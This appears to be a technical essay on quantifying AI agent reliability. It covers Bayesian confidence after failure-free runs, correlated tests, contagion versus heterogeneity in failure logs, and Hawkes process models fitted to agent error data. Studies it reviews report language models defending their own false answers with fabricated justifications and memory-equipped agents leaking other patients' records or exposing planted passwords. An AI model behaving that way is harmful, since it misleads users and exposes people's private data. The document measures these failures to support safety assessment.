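The agent service would have passed a test of this kind and then failed. Someone who was 82% confident at launch that the service was perfect could, after seven clean months, have been 95% confident that it would complete another 700,000 tasks without failure. The first failure came about 50,000 tasks later. The argument no longer applies once a system has failed, because its failure probability cannot be zero.

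Moving to a new environment also interrupts the record, but part of the old evidence can still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 200 clean scenarios in the new environment yield 84% confidence alone and 90% when combined with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old one.

### Test results that depend on one another

All these results assume that one run's outcome does not affect the next. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that this assumption can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". The assumption can fail when software receives a long series of easy inputs and then a cluster of hard ones, or when a first failure corrupts its internal state and causes more failures.

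They represent this with the Klotz model, which has two unknowns. One is x, the overall chance that a run fails. The other is r, the chance that a failure on one run is followed by a failure on the next. If r equals x, the runs are independent, and if r is larger, failures cluster. For the overall chance to stay at x, a failure must follow a success with probability x(1 − r) / (1 − x). The probability of n clean runs is then

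(1 − x) × [1 − x(1 − r) / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

When r equals x, this reduces to (1 − x)^n. When r is 1, it equals 1 − x however large n is. Within a single test, such a system fails either every time or never, so a system with a poor x can pass a test of any length.

An assessor who even slightly doubts that failures are independent has to allow for that doubt. In the earlier example, e = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and the prior confidence is 90%. The last column below applies Salako and Zhao's theorem to this example for an assessor who also thinks there is a 1% chance that failures cluster.

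| Clean runs | Confidence if runs are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 4,000 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

After about 5,000 runs, every further success lowers the confidence. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly have failed at least once in 100,000, so 100,000 successes in a row are better explained by a test that cannot reveal failures, perhaps because its inputs are all easy or because the checking program misses wrong answers. The system could also be much better than e, but the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs gives that possibility no weight.

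Confidence that the system is perfect provides that third explanation. If the assessor could defend the same 90% as confidence that the failure probability is exactly zero, the last column would level off at 98.9%. It would not reach 100% because a useless test produces the same failure-free record as a perfect system.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to tests with failures. An assessor can end up more confident after a few failures than after none. A failure followed by a success rules out the extreme case in which the system either always fails or never fails. After enough further successes, a low failure probability becomes the best explanation, and confidence can approach certainty. This requires a much longer test, particularly if two of the failures came in a row. If the assessor began with too little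 confidence in the system and too much suspicion of clustering, confidence stays at zero however long the test goes on.

Salako and Zhao advise assessors to work out before a test whether their prior evidence is strong enough for the test to help. They also say that a long record without failures needs separate evidence against the pessimistic explanations for it. In an AI evaluation, assessors could insert known failures to see whether the grader catches them, because another 50,000 clean runs through the same grader would not settle whether it misses failures.

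### Failure logs that omit the type of failure

The conservative method can also give overly optimistic results when a log leaves out detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's next planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. They compare an assessor who knows only the number of failures with one who also knows their types.

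With no failures, both assessors need the same amount of testing. Suppose the monitor then raises one false alarm, and both assessors have assumed a floor for the total failure probability but not for each type. The assessor with the detailed log has to consider a prior in which a good monitor occasionally misses hazards but never raises false alarms. Under that prior, the false alarm proves that the monitor is not good, so confidence falls to zero and no further testing can restore it. The assessor with the vague log sees only "one failure", which could be a good monitor missing a hazard, so a finite number of clean runs can restore confidence.

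The second assessor is more confident because they know less, even though both assessors used a method designed to be cautious. The method guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and model each assessor gives it. If the assessors can defend a floor for each type of failure, the gap becomes finite but stays large. In Salako and Muhammad's example, after about 900 billion clean classifications and one failure, the assessor with the detailed log needs about ten trillion more clean classifications, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor with the vague log.

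When the types are missing, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures between the types and using the lowest result. That restores the guarantee, but if the only floor is on the total, it also gives zero confidence after any failure. An agent service that records deleted data and leaked messages together as "unauthorised actions" has the same problem. It can avoid this only by recording the types separately and having grounds, in advance, for a floor on each.

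Their analysis covers missing labels but not wrong ones. Wrong labels are likely for this kind of monitor, because a safe outcome after the car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake. Somebody has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked, usually by simulation.

### Are the worst-case priors too pessimistic?

The obvious objection is that nobody believes these priors. No engineer thinks that a car's fatality rate must be either exactly a hundredth of a human driver's or slightly above it. When failures have occurred, the least favourable prior also depends on the test results, so an assessor could not have written it down before testing.

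Salako and Muhammad argue that an assessor could have held these beliefs without contradicting any of the stated evidence. They do not think that anyone should hold them, and they accept that an assessor could not have chosen to be this sceptical in advance. Salako and Zhao likewise argue that assessors should take a prior's consequences seriously if the evidence cannot rule it out. An assessor who finds the result absurd must know something that the stated beliefs leave out, and can add it to them.

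Adding a belief can greatly change the result. With a floor of one failure per 100 million tasks, the agent company's confidence fell to 22% after its first failure. If the company could also have defended 99% confidence, at launch, that its service would fail fewer than three times per million tasks, the same failure would have left it with 92%. Its confidence fell as low as 22% mostly because it had stated no belief about rates between one and three per million.

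This reply justifies using the method to check safety claims, but not to estimate risk. The company's original beliefs are also consistent with a prior that places all its doubt between one and three per million, and under that prior its confidence in the claim is 100% both before and after the failure. The result should therefore be reported as a range from 22% to 100%. The lower end suits a regulator deciding whether a developer has proved its safety claim. It is a poor guide for an insurer setting a premium or for anyone choosing between two systems, since one system may have a lower figure only because its assessor stated fewer prior beliefs.

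The method also cannot supply the prior confidence it starts from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, proved free of safety faults over long use, and then lowering that fraction somewhat. Bishop and colleagues point out that such confidence can be badly wrong even when development is expensive. They cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

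Machine learning has less of a record to draw on, and engineers cannot yet prove that a learned system's design is correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore look to simpler safety subsystems for the prior confidence, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The agent company's equivalent is its permission check. The company could defend a high prior confidence that the check blocks every action on a fixed list, but not that the list contains every action a customer would have refused.

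## Whether past failures cause new ones or only reveal the risk

Salako and Zhao's model of dependent tests allows failures to cluster but does not explain why they do. One explanation is heterogeneity. Systems or settings differ in their failure rates in ways the observer cannot see directly, and a failure suggests that this system or setting has one of the higher rates. The other explanation is contagion, in which a failure itself raises the chance of the next.

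Differences between deployments can be enough to make it look as though a failure has damaged the system. Suppose half of all deployments of an agent fail on 1% of tasks and the other half on 0.01%, and nobody can tell which kind a given deployment is. The chance that its first task fails is the average, about 0.5%. If that task does fail, the deployment is 99% likely to be the worse kind, because that kind fails a hundred times as often. The estimated chance of failure on the next task therefore doubles to about 1%, even though the system hasn't changed.

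Now suppose that every deployment starts with a 0.5% chance of failure, and that a failure leaves a false statement in the agent's context (the text it works from), which doubles the chance to 1%. The operator would see the same two figures, but the best response would be different.

| Response to the failure | Chance of failure on the next task if deployments differ | Chance if the failure did the damage |
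|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1% | 1% |
| Clear the context and restart | 1% | 0.5% |
| Switch to another deployment at random | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Contagion is therefore a reason to restart the system, and heterogeneity is a reason to replace it. Repeatedly restarting a bad deployment gains nothing, and replacing a sound one is unnecessary when a restart would be enough. The hidden difference can also lie in the work. If one customer sends unusually hard tasks, a replacement agent will do no better.

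The economist James Heckman drew the same distinction for unemployment in 1981. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because their prospects were worse from the start. A temporary jobs scheme has lasting benefits only if unemployment itself damages people's prospects.

### Accidents in a shell factory

Greenwood and Yule (1920) studied an earlier version of this statistical problem in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*. They asked whether chance alone explained repeated accidents to the same factory worker. One of their data sets covers nearly 650 women who made six-inch high-explosive shells.

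| Accidents in five weeks | Women observed | Expected if all had the same constant risk | Expected if risks differed between women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

If every woman had the same constant risk, the accident counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The observed variance is about 1.5 times the mean, because more women had no accidents, and more had three or more, than a Poisson distribution predicts. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and Waymo's monthly disengagement counts showed it too.

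Greenwood and Yule considered both explanations, and expected both to play some part in reality. To represent contagion, they let a worker's risk take a new value after each accident. They found a general solution, but it took heavy arithmetic and the estimated risks were imprecise. Heterogeneity was much easier to handle. They gave each worker a constant accident rate and assumed that the rates followed a gamma distribution across the workforce. With shape a and rate b, the probability of k accidents in an exposure t is then

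Γ(a + k) / (k! Γ(a)) × (b / (b + t))^a × (t / (b + t))^k

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This is the negative binomial distribution. Its mean is at/b, and its variance is larger than the mean by a factor of 1 + t/b. The last column of the table shows how well it fits.

A good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism a model assumes. Greenwood and Yule acknowledged that they chose the gamma distribution for convenience. They had also tried a model that treats accidents as balls falling into pigeon-holes, in which a worker's accident makes that worker more likely to have another and everyone else less likely to have one. They considered the effect on everyone else absurd, yet the model fitted the shell workers' counts fairly well.

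### Why one history cannot tell them apart

In 1923, Eggenberger and Pólya arrived at the same distribution from the opposite direction, with a model of contagion. They imagined an urn of coloured balls. Suppose it holds one red ball, for failure, and 99 black ones, for success. Somebody draws a ball at random, then puts it back along with another of the same colour. A red draw raises the chance of red on the next draw from 1/100 to 2/101. After n draws, s of them red, the chance is

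(1 + s) / (100 + n)

This is the beta-binomial estimate for a prior with α = 1 and β = 99. In the beta-binomial model, the chance of failure is fixed and the analyst is only learning what it is, whereas drawing a red ball from the urn raises the chance that the next one is red. Laplace's rule of succession corresponds to an urn that starts with one ball of each colour.

The urn also has a continuous version, the Pólya process. Pfeifer, in the encyclopedia entry *Pólya-Lundberg Process*, gives its intensity after n events and an exposure t. If m is the starting rate and c is the proportion by which an immediate first event would raise it, the intensity is

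m(1 + cn) / (1 + cmt)

Setting a = 1/c and b = 1/(cm) turns this into

(a + n) / (b + t)

which is the posterior mean of a constant failure rate with a gamma prior. In the Pólya process, every event raises the intensity. In the gamma-Poisson model, every event raises only the estimate. Since the intensity at each moment determines the probability of every possible history, the two models give every history the same probability.

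The agent service's log shows how this works. Take the company's prior, with a = b = 1 and exposure in millions of tasks. The failures came at 0.75, 0.83 and 0.86 million tasks, and the log ends at 1 million. If failures are contagious, the likelihood of the log is the intensity at each failure multiplied by the chance of no failures in between:

- The three intensities are 1/1.75, 2/1.83 and 3/1.86.
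- The chances of the four stretches without failures are 1/1.75, (1.75/1.83)^2, (1.83/1.86)^3 and (1.86/2)^4.

Most terms cancel, leaving (1 × 2 × 3) / 2^4, or 6/16. If the rate is constant but unknown, the likelihood is the average of λ^3 × exp(−λ) over the prior, which is also 3! / 2^4 = 6/16. Neither result depends on the dates, so a longer log would not help.

The shell factory's managers had the same difficulty. Under the fitted negative binomial, a woman with no accidents in the first five weeks should expect about 0.3 accidents in the next five weeks, while a woman with three should expect about 1.3. The forecast is the same whether the accidents had shaken her confidence or she had always worked at a more dangerous bench, but moving her would help only in the second case.

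Statisticians came to call the two explanations "true" and "false" contagion, terms that appear in the title of Bates and Neyman's *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness. 2. True or False Contagion* (1952). William Feller had pointed out in 1943 that both lead to the same distribution, according to *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016). The counts cannot separate the two explanations, but an operator who restarts the system will get different results depending on which is true. The 2016 paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that the dichotomy is false.

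More than two processes can also produce these counts. Entomologists use the negative binomial for larvae that hatch from groups of eggs, where the groups appear at random and vary in size. Faulty software updates that each set off a batch of failures would have a similar effect, without any failure causing another. Kemp and Kemp (2005), in *Accident Proneness*, review five competing models of accidents and note that more than one of them can produce the same count distributions. They judge that trying to identify the right model has been largely ineffective as a way of reducing accidents.

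### Evidence that can separate them

The models match exactly only if contagion takes an unusual form. In the Pólya process, a failure raises the intensity by 1/(b + t), so a late failure raises it less than an early one, and the effect of all past failures shrinks as total exposure grows. Real contagion would probably be different. For example, an agent misled by a false statement in its context might fail several times within an hour, then return to normal when the session ends.

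An analyst can look for contagion of this kind in the timing of failures across many systems. Suppose each system has its own constant failure rate, and the analyst picks out those with exactly two failures in ten months. The two failures should fall within a month of each other in about 19% of these systems, however much the rates differ between systems. If they do so in 40%, constant rates cannot fully explain the timing. Contagion is one possible explanation, but a month of hard tasks would also bring failures close together.

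Comparing identical copies of an agent removes some of the ambiguity. If an operator assigns tasks at random to many copies, they should all start with the same failure rate. If failure counts then vary more across copies than chance would predict, that would suggest something after launch changed the rates.

Contagion also requires some way for one failure to affect later tasks. The agent service completed 80,000 tasks between its first and second failures, and 30,000 between its second and third. If every task starts with an empty context and the tasks share no files or stored memory, it is hard to see how the first failure could have caused the second. Before fitting any model, the company can check whether its tasks are isolated in this way.

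If there is a link, the company can test whether the earlier failure is the cause by restarting agents at random. After each failure, the software would randomly either clear the agent's context or let the agent continue. If the restarted agents then failed less often, something in the old context was contributing to failures. It might not be the earlier failure, because a restart also shortens the context, and models often do worse with long contexts. The company should therefore also restart some agents that have not failed and see whether they improve as much.

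The most direct test is to insert errors into histories at random. Because the experimenter decides which histories contain an error, the error cannot be a sign of a worse system or a harder task, as it could be in ordinary logs like those that Yan and colleagues studied. Such experiments would be unethical in a shell factory, but they are easy with a language model, because its history is text that anyone running the model can edit.

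### Language models and their own mistakes

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), an early study, used something close to a restart. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "yes" or "no" before any reasoning. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. After each wrong answer, the model went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, then justified this with a false factorization, 13 × 745.

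Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked the same model about the false claim alone. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. A lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain most of these errors, and the earlier answer in the context probably caused them. But the checks were easier than the original questions, and a model inclined to say "no" would also have done well because every claim was false.

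Asking the models to think step by step eliminated wrong answers on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on the prime number questions. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, about 95% of those answers contained a false claim that it could separately recognise as false. Both models are now several generations old.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked successive factual claims in longer answers by open models and calculated how much more likely a false claim was after another false claim than after a true one. The ratio rose with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71. Some topics are harder and produce many false claims in a row, so Chakrabarti also looked only at answers that contained both true and false claims. A false claim was still more likely after another false one.

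Even with that restriction, the ratio doesn't isolate contagion. Mixed answers still differ in difficulty, which pushes the ratio up. Selecting only mixed answers also pushes it down, because in an answer with a fixed number of false claims, each false claim leaves fewer for the rest of the answer.

Chakrabarti also had a stronger model steer the weaker one away from words on which the two differed unusually sharply. Steering only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the false claims that would have followed. This shows that those later errors were avoidable, but the stronger model's help might have prevented them whether or not the first error contributed to them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

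Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the more decisive experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models could do the first turn nearly perfectly, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

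An early mistake makes every later total wrong, even if all later additions are right. Sinha and colleagues avoided counting this as contagion by scoring each turn on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. They then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

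Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn even with an error-free history, so a long context does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of inserted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as errors were added. Past errors made new ones more likely, and heterogeneity cannot explain this result because the experimenters chose the errors.

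Larger models still showed the effect, but the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not. They were equally accurate on turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in the preceding text. The second is that the software deletes their earlier reasoning after each turn, and the models did not look back at their old answers.

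Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their earlier work had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes in the checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This partial restart suits the running-total task because the model needs only the last total to continue. Earlier turns are harder to drop when an agent is halfway through a software project.

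The size of the effect probably depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) reports that a simple counter holds up where the running total fails. It attributes the difference to the work in each turn, since the counter only goes up by one, while the total needs a lookup and a two-digit addition.

It is less clear how often real agents fail this way. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled the effect in their experiment. These are judgements about observed runs with no inserted errors, so a hard task could have caused both the earlier and the later mistakes. I would not assume that thinking models are immune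 in such settings. The evidence for their immunity comes from one family of models on one arithmetic task, and an agent that has deleted the wrong file will then have a harder task however carefully it reasons.

### Agents that remember earlier tasks

Many agents now store notes from one task to use in later ones, so an operator can no longer assume that each task starts afresh. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether routine use alone makes such agents less safe. In one example, an AI assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's records.

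In the first experiment, an email agent with memory processed 1,867 messages from a single Enron employee's mailbox, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. Its violations accumulated, but so did those of an agent without memory. Enron was approaching collapse, and the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. An analyst who saw only the first agent's log could easily have blamed its memory for violations that were partly due to the changing emails.

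To separate the two, Al-Tawaha and colleagues filled each agent's memory with the first 200 interactions from a stream of office work, then the first 400, and so on. They asked the same 40 questions each time, without storing the answers. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe response, the same model without memory gave a safe one, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in memory.

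Violations usually rose as memory filled up. In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, the designs that search widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30–50%, while a design that favours recent material stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. A random sample of questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

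To test whether the rise came from the amount of stored material or the order in which it arrived, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. The upward trend largely remained after the block shuffle, and several designs still showed it after the full shuffle. One design, which stores memories in a tree, had far fewer violations after the full shuffle. For most designs, the content mattered more than the order. This result fits poorly with any model in which only recent events raise the risk, although such a model might suit the design that favours recent material.

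A second experiment used agents that keep their memory in plain text files and can run commands on a developer's computer. The researchers filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, harmless work, planted fake passwords, and gave the agents 20 ordinary development jobs. The agents exposed passwords more often as memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% on one platform but reached 30% on the other. Those rates are only two and six failures out of 20 jobs, so the increase across all seven combinations is better evidence than any single rate.

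Neither experiment demonstrates contagion. The stored material was routine, and a failure on one test question could not affect the next, because the agents did not store their answers. Risk rose with use, whether or not anything had gone wrong before. In a log, this would look much like contagion, with few failures early and more later, and clearing the memory would help in both cases. But an operator who waited for a failure before clearing it would let the risk grow in the meantime.

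It also makes a clean record weaker evidence of future safety. If the agent service stored notes from every task, its first 750,000 tasks without a failure would have been evidence of a low failure rate, but they would also have filled the memory that could raise that rate. The company could rely on that record only for a memory about as full as the agent's was during those tasks.

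## Models in which one failure makes the next more likely

A failure usually makes another more likely only for a while, because the session ends or somebody repairs the damage. The Pólya urn can't represent this, since every ball added stays in the urn. Analysts normally use a Hawkes process instead, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Seismologists adopted it for earthquakes and aftershocks, and analysts later applied it to finance, crime and cyber insurance.

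### A baseline plus fading jumps

In a Hawkes process the intensity has a constant baseline, and every failure adds a jump that then fades. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, note that most analysts assume exponential fading:

intensity at time t = μ + Σ α × exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over every failure before time t, and tᵢ is the date of failure i. The baseline μ is the rate of failures that no earlier failure triggered. Each failure immediately raises the intensity by the jump α, and this extra intensity decays at rate β. With β = 1 per month, 37% of a jump remains after one month and 14% after two. (These are not the α and β of the beta distribution.) If α is zero, past failures have no effect and the model is a Poisson process.

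Adding up a jump's effect over all future time gives the branching ratio, η = α/β, which is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers. Those failures can trigger others, so a baseline failure leads on average to η failures in the next generation, η² in the one after that, and so on. Counting the first failure, the average total is 1 / (1 − η), which is two failures when η is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If η is 1 or more, the average total is infinite and the process has no stable long-run rate.

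*A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), a paper on pain episodes in sickle cell disease, derives the long-run mean in one line. Every event comes either from the baseline or from another event, so the mean m must satisfy m = μ + ηm, which gives

m = μ / (1 − η)

The branching ratio is therefore also the share of all failures that other failures triggered.

### The agent service after its third failure

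Suppose the agent service has a baseline of 0.2 failures a month, a jump of 0.5 and a decay rate of 1 per month. Its branching ratio is then 0.5 and its long-run mean is 0.4 failures a month. The table compares its intensity with the constant-rate model's estimate, which uses the company's earlier prior of one failure in a million tasks. The service takes ten months to run a million tasks, so the prior has shape 1 and rate 10 when exposure is counted in months.

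| Moment | Hawkes intensity (failures a month) | Constant-rate estimate (failures a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first failure, month 7.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Just after it | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Just before the second failure, month 8.3 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Just after it | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Just before the third failure, month 8.6 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Just after it | 1.24 | 0.22 |
| Month 10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
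| Month 12, if nothing else fails | 0.23 | 0.18 |

In the six weeks after the third failure, the Hawkes intensity falls by 63%, while the constant-rate estimate falls by only 7%. Just after that failure, the chance of another within a month is 57% under the Hawkes model, compared with 19% under the constant-rate model. By month 10, the two figures are 30% and 18%. If the company can provide extra supervision for only a few weeks, the Hawkes estimates are a reason to start at once, whereas under the constant-rate model those weeks are hardly riskier than later ones.

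The first seven and a half months without failures lower the constant-rate estimate by more than 40% but leave the Hawkes intensity at 0.2, because this calculation takes the baseline as known. A fuller analysis would put a prior on the baseline, jump and decay rate, and those months would then lower the estimated baseline.

Clustering also affects how the expected number of failures converts to the probability of at least one. At month 10, the Hawkes model predicts an average of 0.44 failures in the following month. If failures were independent, that would mean a 36% chance of at least one. Under the model, the chance is 30%, because some of the expected failures are follow-ups that would arrive in the same month as the failure that triggered them.

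Aigner and Chavez-Demoulin (2020), in *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes*, describe the baseline and all earlier events as competing to cause the next one. The probability that a particular source caused a failure is its share of the intensity just before that failure. For the service's third failure, the probabilities are 27% for the baseline, 23% for the first failure and 50% for the second. These percentages are right only if the model is. Engineers might trace all three failures to the same faulty permission check, in which case none of them triggered another.

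### Fitting the model to a log

An analyst usually estimates the baseline, jump and decay rate by finding the values that make the observed log most probable. The quantity to maximise is

log-likelihood = Σ ln(intensity at tᵢ) − total intensity over the whole record

The first term is higher when the intensity was high at the times failures occurred. The second term penalizes high intensity at any time, which stops the analyst from fitting the failure log by predicting failures constantly.

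With natural logarithms, this score is measured in nats. If one model scores one nat higher than another, the observed log is about 2.7 times (a factor of e) as probable under the first model as under the second. The table gives four models' scores for the agent service's log, with time in months.

| Baseline | Branching ratio | Decay rate | Log-likelihood | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | none | −6.61 | 0.30 |
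| 0.18 | 0.4 | 2 | −6.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 1 | −6.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −6.02 | 0.80 |

The worked Hawkes example in the third row fits 0.6 nats better than the best constant-rate model in the first row, so it makes the failure log 1.8 times as probable. This is weak evidence for the Hawkes model, because a model with two extra adjustable numbers can always fit the same data at least as well. Unlike in the Pólya process, the dates of the failures affect the fit. If the three failures had come at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 months, the constant-rate model would have fit 1.3 nats better.

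The three Hawkes rows have log-likelihoods within 0.1 nats of one another, even though their long-run means range from 0.3 to 0.8 failures a month. Three failures are too few to distinguish a service in which failures rarely trigger others from one in which most failures are triggered by earlier ones. Laub and colleagues also cite a warning that when the likelihood is flat, the software's search for the best fit may not converge, or its result may depend on an arbitrary starting point.

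### Several types of failure

Failures of one type can trigger failures of another. In a Hawkes model with several types, each type has its own intensity, and every ordered pair has its own jump and decay. Yan and colleagues distinguish action errors, such as an invalid command, from state errors, false claims about the project or its environment. In one of their sessions, 5.3 minutes in, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later it reported that a piece of login setup was missing, although it had already inspected the source code containing that setup.

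Effects between types can make a process unstable even when each type looks harmless alone. Suppose each action error triggers 0.2 further action errors and 0.9 state errors on average, and each state error triggers 0.2 state errors and 0.9 action errors. Each error then leads to 1.1 others, so errors multiply without limit. An analyst who considered only how often each type triggers itself would see a branching ratio of 0.2. The general test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of branching ratios is below 1. (An eigenvalue here is the factor by which errors multiply from one generation to the next, once the mix of types has settled.)

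The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of types. Brisley, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, modelled violent incidents in twelve wards of a forensic psychiatric hospital, which means 144 pairs. They also let incidents that set off an alarm have a different effect, because patients throughout the hospital could hear it. Even with more than five thousand incidents over six and a half years, they found that constraining the model greatly improved its predictions. An AI operator with a few dozen incidents could estimate very few of the effects between pairs.

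### Error histories in coding agents and simulated tasks

Yan and colleagues tested whether taking earlier errors into account improves prediction in two collections of agent records. The first, AgentLogs, contains records of coding agents working on GitHub. They kept 163 sessions from five software projects, with 161 errors in total (50 action errors and 111 state errors). They excluded any session in which they could not determine whether an action or claim was wrong.

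The test set was the latest 40% of each project's tasks, which came to 78 sessions with 52 errors, and the models were fitted to the rest. In the Hawkes model, each error's effect on the rate of later errors fades over a few minutes. In the comparison model, past errors have no effect, but the error rate can vary with the project, the type of error, the AI model and the age of the session.

The Hawkes model predicted the timing of errors better than the comparison model by 10.0 nats, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. This means it assigned the observed timing a probability about 23,000 times as high, though the factor is only 20 at the lower end of the interval. Even at the central estimate, the gain per error is modest, averaging 0.19 nats over 52 errors, or a factor of about 1.2. The Hawkes model gained another 5.2 nats by better predicting whether an error would be an action error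 or a state error.

The evidence for clustering comes from only eight of the 78 test sessions. Of the others, 49 had no errors and 21 had one. The model's memory starts empty in each session, so it could raise the predicted intensity only for the 23 errors that followed another in the same session, all of which were in those eight sessions.

The combined gain for timing and type was positive in four of the five projects and slightly negative (−0.2 nats) in the fifth, an app called c:geo. The training sessions for c:geo contained no action errors, so neither model could learn much about such errors from them. On an earlier, smaller test set of 26 sessions and 20 errors, the timing gain was only 1.9 nats, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5. Yan and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory because they had examined the data and tried other settings before they enlarged the test set.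 The published intervals do not include uncertainty from that exploration or from mistakes in the provisional error labels.

Measuring exposure in clock time is also a problem, because an agent that works in short bursts separated by long pauses will make errors close together even if every action carries the same risk. The sessions lasted six days on average, including setup and idle time, but in one reviewed batch of 209 sessions, agents took only about 45 recorded actions per session. The comparison model can allow for a burst at the start of a session, but not for later ones.

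The second collection, ODCV-Bench, has no timestamps, so the analysis avoids this problem by counting decisions instead of minutes. It records 12 AI models working through 40 scenarios with conflicting goals and constraints. Yan and colleagues scored 9,017 decisions from 950 runs and found 270 with a technical failure, such as a missing argument or a call to a tool that does not exist. In 111 of these, the same run had already had a failure. Adding a memory of past failures improved prediction by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 7.0.

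That comes to 38 nats over the whole collection, or 0.14 per failure. In the model fitted to all the data, one failure adds about 0.07 to the expected failures per tool call at the next decision, and about 0.02 two decisions after that. The immediate effect is large compared with the overall failure rate of 3% of decisions, but it fades quickly.

ODCV-Bench offers better evidence of clustering than AgentLogs because it has many more repeated failures and a better measure of exposure. But it does not show that failures cause one another, since an agent that tries to run a missing program may fail twice in a row because the program is still missing. The memory also helped more on combinations of model and scenario left out of the fitting (38 nats) than it did when the fit included every combination (12 nats). This suggests that the memory helps partly by revealing which combinations are prone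 to failure, which is an effect of heterogeneity rather than contagion.

### Shared causes that look like contagion

A Hawkes model with a constant baseline can explain a busy period only as failures triggering other failures. If something outside the model raises the failure rate for a while, the analyst will mistake its effect for contagion. Suppose the agent company's records show that one customer sent unusually hard tasks throughout months 8 and 9. A model with 1.1 failures a month in that period and 0.1 a month otherwise scores −2.7 on the failure log, 3.3 nats better than the Hawkes example, although in this model no failure affects any other. An analyst who picked those two months because the failures fell in them could make almost any failure log seem to support such a model, so the evidence for the hard tasks must come from something other than the timing of the failures.

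Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, measured how large the mistake can be. They were disputing a claim that the branching ratio of financial markets had been close to 1 for years. They joined simulated stretches of independent events with different rates and fitted a Hawkes model to the combined series. The estimated ratio was close to 1, although the true value was 0.

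The estimated branching ratio can also be too high when some failures really do trigger others. In another simulation, two stretches both had a branching ratio of 0.5, but their baselines differed by 40%. The estimate for the combined record was 0.9, which would imply to a risk analyst ten failures for every baseline failure instead of two. When the baselines differed by 60%, the estimate reached 1. Both simulations used a model in which the influence of past events fades slowly, so it can link events far apart in time.

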